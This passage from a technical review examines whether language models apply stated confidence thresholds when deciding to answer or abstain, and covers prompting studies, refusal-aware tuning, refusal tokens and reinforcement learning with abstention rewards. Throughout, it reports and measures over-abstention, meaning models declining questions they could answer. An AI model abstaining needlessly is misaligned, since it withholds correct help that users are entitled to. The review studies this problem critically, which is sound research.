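| GPT-4o's confidence | Stated threshold 10% | Stated threshold 50% | Stated threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 78% | 93% |
| 80% | 24% | 53% | 80% |
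| 95% | 11% | 32% | 63% |

GPT-4o clearly responds to the stated threshold, since every row rises from left to right. The threshold's standardised effect was about as large as that of confidence (1.03 against 1.09). But GPT-4o abstains too much. In seven of the nine cells, its confidence exceeds the threshold, so it should always answer, yet it abstains between 11% and 78% of the time. Even when its confidence is 70 points above the threshold (80% against 10%), it abstains on about a quarter of questions. Bad confidence scores don't explain these errors, because the calculation takes the scores as given.

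Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than needless abstentions. The other models departed from the instruction in different ways. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise in the stated threshold of 1.49 points in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. DeepSeek's value is close to 1, which means it weighed confidence and the threshold almost equally, but it may still have been biased towards answering or abstaining, and so switched between them at the wrong point.

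Gemma's result also depended on the wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect overall. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The value of 0.66 therefore comes from a wording the team chose because Gemma responded strongly to it.

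### Scoring rules in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state such a threshold. They argue that a model can't choose well between guessing and abstaining unless it is told the penalty for an error, just as a student guesses more freely in an exam without negative marking. They call a question "open rubric" if its text states the scoring rule. Under their instruction for a 75% threshold, the model should abstain if its chance of being correct is lower than that, and abstaining earns 75% of the credit. A model that adapts to the rule can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and a benchmark can test both behaviors with the same questions.

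In their SimpleQA test of four leading models, Kalai and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also helped their scores. With a penalty of 1 point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, average scores changed as follows:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
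| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A consistency check raised scores further. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This raised GPT-5's score with the stated rule from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

Forbidding abstention produced the largest change. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of questions unanswered when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and 1.5% when the prompt told it never to abstain. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The instruction controls whether this model guesses, but the result doesn't show whether the model can act on a particular confidence threshold.

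Kalai and colleagues take the four larger models' negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 as a sign of overconfidence. A model would also score below zero if its confidence were accurate but it failed to apply the threshold. Their test can't separate the two explanations because it didn't measure confidence alongside the decision to answer. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary use.

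### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded models' stated confidence and whether they answered or abstained. They told the models that a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost L points, with L ranging up to 100. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10, and only above 99% when it is 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

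The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence didn't change with it. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Two of the paper's measures compare each decision with the one implied by the model's stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match. Normalised regret is zero when the decision matches and otherwise equals the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. This distance is the loss from a wrong decision under Chow's rule, with stated confidence in place of η. Dividing the average regret by the share of mismatched decisions therefore gives the average distance from the threshold for those decisions. The table gives this distance for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

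| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Average distance of mismatches | Utility, model decides | Utility, threshold applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | 14 points | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | 31 points | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 46 points | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 7 points | −0.85 | −0.17 |
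| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | 20 points | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 49% | 5 points | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano's mismatched decisions were 46 points from the threshold on average, so noise in scores near the threshold can't explain them. The model typically answered when its stated confidence was about 50%, even though the rules required more than 90%.

A model can have a short distance in this table and still make badly wrong decisions. GPT-4.1-mini's mismatches lay only 7 points from the threshold, but about 7% of its answers were right while its stated confidence was 91%. Measured by η, most of its decisions to answer were wrong by a wide margin. High policy consistency can also mislead, because a model that reports certainty on every question is consistent if it answers them all.

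Consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and fell abruptly from 10 upwards. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as unstable behaviour, but a model that always answers would produce it too. The threshold is 83% at a penalty of 5, which is below the confidence that many of these models usually state, and 91% at a penalty of 10. Consistency can therefore fall because the threshold has risen above the models' stated confidence, even if their behaviour has not changed.

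Applying the threshold outside the model, to its stated confidence, improved utility (a score that the paper adjusts for the size of the penalty) for all ten models, but none reached zero, the score for never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest because its stated confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions. This is a serious possibility, because stated confidence correlated only weakly with answer probability in Kumaran's experiments.

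### One line of formatting

To follow a stated threshold, a model must treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being correct, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to find out which of these steps fails by testing 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from three stages of training in each of four openly documented families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions had short factual answers, and the prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording.

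At a threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

| Abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
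| Mean of 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

Two results count against the possibility that abstention stayed flat only because, at 93%, it had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention had room to rise but fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. In four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. By comparison, an external threshold on a recalibrated score cut the share of questions answered from 46% to 4% over the same range.

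Other changes of wording affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking for a brief reply lowered the rate to 9%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Moon stated five thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99 and counted the questions that a checkpoint declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints, with a mean of 13.5%. If a model's confidence stayed fixed and it compared that confidence with the threshold, these reversals couldn't occur, even if the confidence was badly calibrated. Moon's design can't rule out that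 stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence.

The size of this effect depends on what counts as abstaining. The language model that graded the replies classified many as giving no answer even though they never declared an abstention. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence, reversals affected 32% to 54% of questions for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for models from other families, mostly because those models hardly ever declared an abstention.

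With the formatting line, reversals were rare, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions, so the models may be comparing their confidence with the threshold but rating nearly every answer below 50%. For instance, the released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and got 32% of those 483 right when Moon forbade it to abstain. On this charitable reading, its decisions are consistent, but its confidence is useless for telling the questions it can answer from those it can't.

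### Supplying the probability

Moon gave the model a probability that its earlier answer was correct, so that it would not have to rely on its own estimate. The prompt contained the question, the earlier answer, this probability and the scoring rule. The model only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. The stated probabilities were 20%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%.

For the four values between 60% and 85%, the right choice is to answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. For 20%, 40% and 95%, the right choice is the same at both thresholds. Moon therefore took the drop in the probability of answering between the two thresholds, averaged it within each group, and subtracted the second average from the first:

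responsiveness = (average drop at 60–85%) − (average drop at 20%, 40% and 95%).

A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure penalizes gradual responses, so a smooth curve centred on the right thresholds might score only 0.22, but 0.037 is still far below that.

The OLMo 3 checkpoints seem to fail at the comparison itself. They gave the supplied probability much more weight than their own assessment of the answer, but hardly used the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted the supplied probability and their own assessment about equally, so their low scores may partly reflect cases where the two differed.

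When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, average responsiveness rose to 0.182. For the Tulu 3 checkpoints, it rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. They could apply the rule to some extent when given only numbers, but not when also given a question and an answer.

Stated confidence had little connection with the decisions either. Under the original wording, the checkpoints answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Moon also compared their abstentions with an equal number selected using P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The checkpoints withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the P(True) selection, but the gap ranged from −29 to +19 across checkpoints and changed with the grading method, so it is weak evidence that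 the models fail to use what they can estimate about their own answers.

### Reconciling the results

A model can respond to its confidence without responding to a stated threshold, because it may apply its own. GPT-4o did something like this when given no threshold. The results conflict only on the effect of stated thresholds, which changed abstention considerably in GPT-4o but very little in Moon's models and in Wang and colleagues' models.

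The different threshold ranges don't account for this. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold from 0% to 100% and Moon mostly from 50% to 90%, but even over Moon's range, abstention on GPT-4o's fitted curve rises by 15 to 31 points at the confidence levels in the table above.

Size is a more plausible explanation. GPT-4o and the four models in Kalai and colleagues' test are much larger than Moon's checkpoints, and all of them reacted to the threshold. In three families that Moon tested at more than one size, the larger model was also more responsive when the prompt supplied the probability. But size alone can't be sufficient. DeepSeek and Qwen3-Next models followed stated thresholds to some degree in Kumaran's experiments but kept answering in those of Wang and colleagues. The versions differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the two DeepSeek models are closely related and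 similar in size.

The form of the question may matter more. In Kumaran's multiple-choice test, abstaining is one of five numbered options, and the model chooses among them with a single token. To abstain in a short-answer test, the model has to begin a different kind of sentence. Moon's formatting line narrows that difference by specifying the abstention reply, and abstention rises steeply, though it still doesn't follow the threshold. Settling the point would require giving the same models the same questions in both forms with a range of thresholds, which none of the four studies did.

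Wang and colleagues also stated penalties, so the model had to work out that losing 10 points per error means answering only when its confidence is above 91%. This extra step probably isn't the main obstacle, since Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with penalties and with thresholds in a small comparison, and in Moon's test the penalty wording produced about as much abstention as the original wording (24% against 20%).

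Prompt wording is the best-documented influence. Changing it took Gemma from no detectable response to a clear one. It also moved Moon's checkpoints between 9% and 55% at nominally the same threshold, or to 91% with the formatting line. A rise in abstention after adding a scoring rule is therefore poor evidence that the model is applying the rule. Better evidence would be abstention that keeps rising as the number in the rule increases, without reversals on individual questions.

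The clearest examples are Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which scored 0.46 and 0.31 on Moon's measure when the prompt supplied the probability of being correct, so they could compare two given numbers reasonably well. On their own answers, with no probability supplied, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Moon cites 2025 work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Both results suggest that some models can make the comparison but don't use their own confidence in it unless the prompt makes that a separate step.

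## Refusal-aware tuning: teaching a model to say "I don't know"

If stating a threshold in the prompt doesn't make a model apply it, training might. The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take questions the model can't answer and train it to reply "I don't know." Researchers call this refusal-aware tuning and call needless abstention over-refusal, although neither term refers here to refusing harmful requests. Finding the right questions is the hard part, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another.

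### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out the procedure that most later work starts from:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer. Questions with a match form the certain set, and the rest form the uncertain set.
3. Each training reply consists of the reference answer, a follow-up question about whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set.
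4. The developers fine-tune the model on both sets, counting only the answer and the statement of certainty in the loss.

The uncertain set therefore still contains the right answers, and the model is trained to produce each one and then express uncertainty about it. The paper also describes a variant that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later methods mostly follow this variant.

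At test time, the model answers and then completes the sentence "I am ...". The R-Tuning team ranked answers by combining the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer. Used this way, R-Tuning produces a trained confidence score to which a developer can apply an external threshold.

The experiments used three early open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured average precision. This is the mean accuracy of the answers released so far, taken each time the threshold drops past another correct answer. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions in 10 of 12 comparisons, across two data sets and both familiar and unfamiliar subject areas. Six of those gains were under one percentage point. Three were between 10 and 17 points, all for the largest model. In two of those three, ordinary fine-tuning had done worse on the 13-billion model than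 on the 7-billion one, so part of the gap comes from a weak baseline. Like the AURC, average precision also depends on the model's overall accuracy, and only a comparison at matched coverage would isolate how well the model chooses which questions to answer.

R-Tuning looks strongest on unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts. The tuned models declined 87% to 99% of them, while the untuned models declined 2% to 28%, even when the prompt allowed them to decline. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

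A variant called R-Tuning-U sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers (the highest entropy) becomes the uncertain set. R-Tuning-U beat the original method in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It always splits the questions at the median entropy, even if the right threshold is elsewhere. Like semantic entropy, it also misses misconceptions that the model repeats, so those questions go into the certain set.

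### Labels from one sample or ten

Sorting questions by a single answer turns a probability into a yes or no. Suppose a model's answers vary between samples and η is the share that are right. The label is then one random draw. A question with η = 0.9 lands in the uncertain set 10% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 lands in the certain set 20% of the time. (A model that always gives its most probable answer gets the same label every time.)

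Some methods therefore take more samples. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), for example, sets the training target by the share of right answers among several attempts. Suppose that developers draw ten answers and label a question "known" if at least seven are right, in order to teach a threshold of 0.7. The number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, so

P(labelled known) = Σ C(10, k) · η^k · (1 − η)^(10−k), summed over k = 7, 8, 9 and 10.

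| η | Labelled known, one sample | Labelled known, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% |

With ten samples, a question with η = 0.6 still gets the wrong label 38% of the time, and one with η = 0.4 gets it 5% of the time. These wrong labels fall mostly near the cut, where they do little harm, whereas labels based on a single sample can be wrong over the whole range of η. With 100 samples and a cut at 70, a question with η = 0.6 would get the wrong label about 2% of the time.

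A model trained on noisy labels can still make good decisions if it sees many similar questions, because it learns how often each label occurs among them. With single draws, its probability of "I am sure" should approach the average η of those questions, so if it always writes the more probable phrase, it will claim to be sure when that average exceeds 0.5. With ten samples and a cut at seven, the threshold should be about 0.65, where both labels are equally likely. The labelling rule therefore sets a threshold even if the developers didn't intend one. Noise does more damage when a question has few similar ones to average over, or when the model memorises individual labels over several passes through the data.

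### Why tuned models abstain too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, start from an earlier result by Cheng and colleagues. Tuning on correctness labels had cut the share of TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly from 45% to 29%. (TriviaQA is a large set of quiz questions.)

Some of that loss may be justified, since a model that abstains when it should will still miss some questions it would have answered correctly. Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy by itself. When Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on ordinary answers, none of them "I don't know", the share of all TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from 66.8% to 55.0%.

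They trace the needless abstentions to two conflicts in the training data. One is a static conflict, in which the model represents two questions almost identically but the questions carry opposite labels. To count these conflicts, they compared the model's internal activations for each "I don't know" question with those for every "known" question, and recorded a conflict if the closest match had a cosine similarity above 0.97. They found many such conflicts. A model trained on these pairs may learn to abstain on both questions.

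In a dynamic conflict, labels that described the model before fine-tuning go out of date as training changes what it can answer. A question the model has since become able to answer still has "I don't know" as its target.

If similar questions have similar η, the static conflict is a near-threshold effect. Opposite labels are then common only around the threshold, where two similar questions might have η = 0.45 and 0.55, or where sampling noise gives different labels to two questions with equal η. If similar questions differ widely in η, the activations don't contain the information needed to tell them apart, and the resulting errors can lie at any distance from the threshold. Zhu and colleagues lean towards this second explanation because they argue that a small change in the activations can make correctness jump. But the probability of the right answer varies smoothly with the activations.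 Correctness jumps when the most probable answer changes, which happens where two answers are nearly tied and the model is uncertain. This supports the near-threshold explanation.

The dynamic conflict does not depend on the threshold in this way. A question can move from η = 0.1 to η = 0.9 during tuning, which makes its old label wrong by a wide margin.

The evidence for dynamic conflicts is weaker than its main figure makes it look. Zhu and colleagues briefly tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, a step they call rehearsal, and measured its correctness before and after. Of the MMLU questions with correctness below 0.5, 69% improved. Correctness on MMLU is the probability the model gives the right option, so any rise counts as an improvement, even one that leaves the question far below 0.5. Only about 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. A general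 flattening of the model's probabilities could produce both figures.

On TriviaQA, the corresponding share was 12% after rehearsal on 1,000 questions and 23% after rehearsal on 8,000. The team estimated correctness on this dataset from ten sampled answers per question, so some apparent gains are due to chance. If η, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, stayed at 0.3, a second set of ten answers would contain more correct ones than the first about 40% of the time.

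### CRaFT and what it changed

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data in two steps. The first removes questions that score below the correctness cut but whose scores did not fall during rehearsal, since the model may be learning them. The second sorts the remaining questions by the model's certainty, which is high when it concentrates its probability on one option or when its ten answers are similar. CRaFT keeps the most certain of the known questions and the least certain of the unknown ones, which leaves a gap between the two groups.

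Both steps remove examples that a model would need to learn to abstain far below the threshold. Correctness can't fall below zero, so on open questions the rule as printed discards every question that the model got wrong all ten times. A figure caption in the same paper describes a looser rule that would keep these questions, because it removes only those whose correctness improved. Selecting the least certain unknown questions also leaves out confident mistakes. The model therefore sees few examples of abstaining on questions where it gives the same wrong answer every time, even though η is lowest on those questions and a wrong answer does the most harm.

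The table gives coverage and selective risk for Llama-3-8B, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The models were trained on MMLU or TriviaQA. ARC-Challenge (school science) and Natural Questions (real search queries) test whether abstention carries over to datasets the models weren't trained on.

| Test set | Untuned: risk at full coverage | Correctness labels: coverage | Correctness labels: risk | CRaFT: coverage | CRaFT: risk |
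|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33% | 86% | 25% | 63% | 15% |
| ARC-Challenge | 19% | 96% | 17% | 87% | 15% |
| TriviaQA | 33% | 59% | 23% | 54% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 60% | 43% | 60% | 47% | 59% |

CRaFT lowers the error rate among released answers, but in most comparisons it also answers fewer questions. Although it is meant to reduce over-refusal, it answered a smaller share of all questions correctly than tuning on plain correctness labels did in seven of eight comparisons, counting those on an older Llama-2 model. CRaFT may still be an improvement, but the two methods differ in coverage, so we can't tell from these figures whether it is better at choosing which questions to answer or just abstains more.

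On Natural Questions, the model tuned on correctness labels left 57% of questions unanswered, but its error rate on the rest was the same as the untuned model's on all questions. If tuning didn't change the quality of the answers, abstaining at random would have worked about as well.

Zhu and colleagues combine right and wrong answers in a single measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

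score = correct − wrong × (correct₀ / wrong₀),

where the terms are shares of all questions and the subscript 0 marks the untuned model. This is a scoring rule with an error penalty of correct₀/wrong₀, so by Chow's rule its threshold equals the untuned model's accuracy. For Llama-3, the score favours answering above η = 0.81 on ARC-Challenge but already above 0.40 on Natural Questions.

By this measure, CRaFT beat correctness labels in all eight comparisons, with the largest gain on MMLU, from 20.4 to 34.0. The ranking can depend on the penalty. If an error on ARC-Challenge loses only one point, correctness labels score higher, at 63.2 against 61.4. Filtering by certainty without the rehearsal step raised the score to 27.2 on MMLU but lowered it from 18.8 to 12.8 on TriviaQA, so the evidence that static conflicts are the main cause is weak for open-ended questions.

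The training mix may also cause needless abstention. Every refusal-tuned model in these experiments, including the one with plain correctness labels, was trained on four "I don't know" replies for each ordinary answer. On the TriviaQA training set, with a cut at 0.5, Llama-3's known and unknown questions are about equally common. A model that learned the 1:4 mix faithfully would answer only when a question seemed more than 81% likely to be labeled "known", compared with about 50% under the natural mix. (This assumes random sampling within each group, which CRaFT does not use.) Even with perfect labels, the model would therefore abstain on questions well above the intended threshold.

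### Training with the threshold in the prompt

All these methods build one threshold into the model. Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to take the threshold from the prompt instead. The training set had 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each with an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, based on recalibrated P(True). Each question appeared under four instructions: no scoring rule, never abstain, a threshold of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.9. When the instruction gave a threshold, the target response was an answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon trained adapters, which are small add-on weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged.

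The test used 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Coverage should therefore be somewhat lower than the training shares but should fall steadily as the threshold rises.

| Stated threshold | Seen in training | Training questions with an estimate above it | Coverage on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | 79% | 17% |
| 0.5 | yes | 56% | 31% |
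| 0.6 | no | 44% | 4% |
| 0.75 | no | 23% | 1% |
| 0.9 | yes | 3% | 0% |

The adapters answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at the stricter threshold of 0.5. They also abstained on 94–95% of the base model's correct answers whose estimated chance of being right was above 0.75, which fits their 1% coverage at that threshold. On held-out questions, they stayed fairly close to the intended share of answers at the two trained thresholds, so they seem to have learned those two instructions but not how answering should change with the threshold. At 0.9, the training target was an answer for only 3.3% of questions, so that instruction taught little beyond always abstaining.

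Adding a line that asked for a reply of a few words raised the adapters' coverage at the 0.75 threshold from 1% to 93–94%. The same line raised the untuned model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so training had not removed this sensitivity. Coverage also varied with the wording of the 75% rule, from 1–2% under one paraphrase to 30–47% under another. When the prompt stated penalties, the adapters answered 32–42% of questions, and they did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

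Moon also tested whether the adapters had learned which questions this particular model can answer correctly. The adapters were better at choosing which questions to answer than a simple rule based on data set, type of fact and popularity. But they did no better than a rule based on how often other models got each question right, or than adapters trained with another model's estimates. Moon concludes that the adapters had learned which questions are generally difficult.

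Training at more thresholds helped. An adapter trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Its decisions reversed as the threshold rose on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% before. At 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training, it also scored better than a model that always abstains. But it abstained too often, answering 27% of questions at 0.5 while an external threshold on the same estimates answered 36%. Its decisions also matched that external threshold less closely than Moon had required in advance. Asking for a brief reply still raised its coverage to 93%. Moon ran this version only once and trained it on 50% more examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

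Qwen2.5-7B did better with the original two thresholds. On a scale where abstaining earns 0 and a right answer earns 1, training raised its score at the untrained threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to +0.088. Qwen's own estimates also made better training labels than another model's. In its training set, the target at 0.9 was an answer for 29% of questions, so it saw many examples of when to answer under the strict instruction. That difference may explain the better result, though this was also a single run, on 500 questions.

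Moon also tried training models to state their confidence, with an external threshold deciding when to abstain. On OLMo 3, two of three adapters gave 29% for about 99% of answers, which is useless for ranking. On Qwen, the adapter used 14 values, and a threshold on them scored +0.074 at 0.75. The OLMo result therefore shows that this training run failed, but it is weak evidence about whether models can learn to state useful confidence.

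The decision adapters caused little unintended harm. With an adapter, OLMo 3 abstained slightly less when the prompt stated no threshold, and it solved 82.5% of 200 school mathematics problems, compared with 76.0% without one.

### Refusal tokens

A developer can also train a model to decide when to decline and still keep the threshold adjustable. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put a refusal token before each training reply that declines and a different token before each one that answers. At the start of each reply, the tuned model assigns a probability to the refusal token. The system inserts that token if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold and otherwise lets the model answer. Raising this threshold makes the system answer more often, the opposite of raising τ.

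In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low cut-off, the model's reply begins with the declining token and corrects the mistake (H. G. Wells published the novel in 1897). With a high cut-off, the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

Jain and colleagues tuned Llama-3 8B on general conversations plus about 10,000 examples of requests it should decline. They tested it on 1,000 requests that it should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Without retraining, they could move the cut-off to get more correct refusals along with more needless ones, or fewer of both. Training with the token gave a better trade-off than training without it when the data included about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble requests the model should decline but deserve an answer. With separate tokens for five kinds of refusal, they could also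 adjust one kind while leaving the others mostly unchanged.

These refusals cover unsafe, incomplete and unsupported requests, and their labels don't depend on what the model knows. The token's probability therefore indicates how closely a request resembles others that deserve a refusal, and doesn't estimate 1 − η. Training the token on R-Tuning's labels would bring its probability closer to that estimate. R-Tuning already produces a similar probability, that of "sure", but only after the model has written its answer. A token at the start saves the computation of writing an answer that the system will withhold, but its probability can't reflect evidence of quality in the answer itself.

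### Tuning with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt, which changes what the model can answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, using Llama and Qwen models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. They sorted questions by how reliably the model answered them without documents, then supplied relevant documents, irrelevant ones or a mixture.

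With ten irrelevant documents in the prompt, the models declined many questions that they had answered reliably without documents. If η is measured without documents, it is far above the threshold for these questions, so the abstentions count as wrong. But the irrelevant text also made the models' answers to these questions less accurate. This lowered η, so some of the abstentions may have been right for the prompt the model received. Labels that developers collect without documents don't reflect this drop in accuracy.

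Replacing one of ten irrelevant documents with a relevant one made the confidence scores much more accurate. On English questions, the Brier score (lower is better) for agreement between 16 sampled answers was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.026 with one relevant document and nine irrelevant ones. These figures exclude questions the model declined to answer.

R-Tuning made the over-refusal worse. In-context fine-tuning reduced it by including both relevant and irrelevant documents in the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues set the target to "I don't know" only when neither the model nor the documents supplied the answer, which trained the model to ignore unhelpful text and rely on its own knowledge. Better abstention didn't reliably improve calibration or overall accuracy, so they added a rule outside the tuned model. The rule uses the model's uncertainty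 with and without the documents to choose whether to answer from the documents, answer without them, or abstain.

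## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Labels for supervised tuning go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the responses the model currently gives. Developers set a reward for each outcome instead of deciding which questions should get "I don't know", and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely.

Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a. The expected reward for answering is

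η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1,

which is greater than a exactly when

η > (1 + a)/2.

An abstention reward of −0.5 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 0.25, a reward of 0 to a threshold of 0.50, and a reward of +0.5 to a threshold of 0.75. In principle, a developer could set any threshold this way, but in experiments on factual questions, changing the reward has had surprisingly little effect on coverage.

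### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a = 0. Their training algorithm, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model gives a group of responses to the same question.
2. A program scores each response.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

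A KL penalty, which grows as the model departs from its starting behaviour, restrains these updates.

With a reward for accuracy alone, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn −1, so a group made up of one of each teaches nothing. With the three-way reward, the abstention comes out ahead. In a group that contains both answers and abstentions, an abstention scores above the mean exactly when the share of right answers among the answers is below (1 + a)/2. The comparison within the group therefore agrees with Chow's rule, at least in direction. (Wei and colleagues describe every group with a right answer as discouraging abstention. But in a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and an abstention, the mean reward is −0.4, so abstaining still gains.)

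The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B without retrieved documents, calculated from averages over four question sets.

| Training | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 62% | 32% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 100% | 63% | 37% |
| R-Tuning | 53% | 63% | 20% |
| TruthRL | 52% | 40% | 31% |

TruthRL answered about as many questions as R-Tuning and made far fewer errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R-Tuning, because the version tested labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. That rule corresponds to a threshold close to zero, while TruthRL's reward corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

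### Three rewards, almost the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. They used three starting models and three sets of factual questions, which gives nine settings. Three of them show the pattern:

| Coverage | a = −0.5 (threshold 0.25) | a = 0 (threshold 0.50) | a = +0.5 (threshold 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
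| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 51.7% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |

Coverage should fall from left to right, but in eight of the nine settings it varied by less than 5 points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it rose by 7.3 points.

The error rates at the strict end are evidence against the narrow range being correct, though it would be if hardly any questions had η between 0.25 and 0.75. On Natural Questions and PopQA, all three models trained with a = +0.5 got between 29% and 39% of their answers wrong. When more than 25% of answers are wrong, answering earns less on average than abstaining, so these models would have scored higher by never answering. The evidence is weaker at the lenient end. The starting models had been wrong on about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer at a = 0, so most of those abstentions were probably right even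 for a threshold of 0.25.

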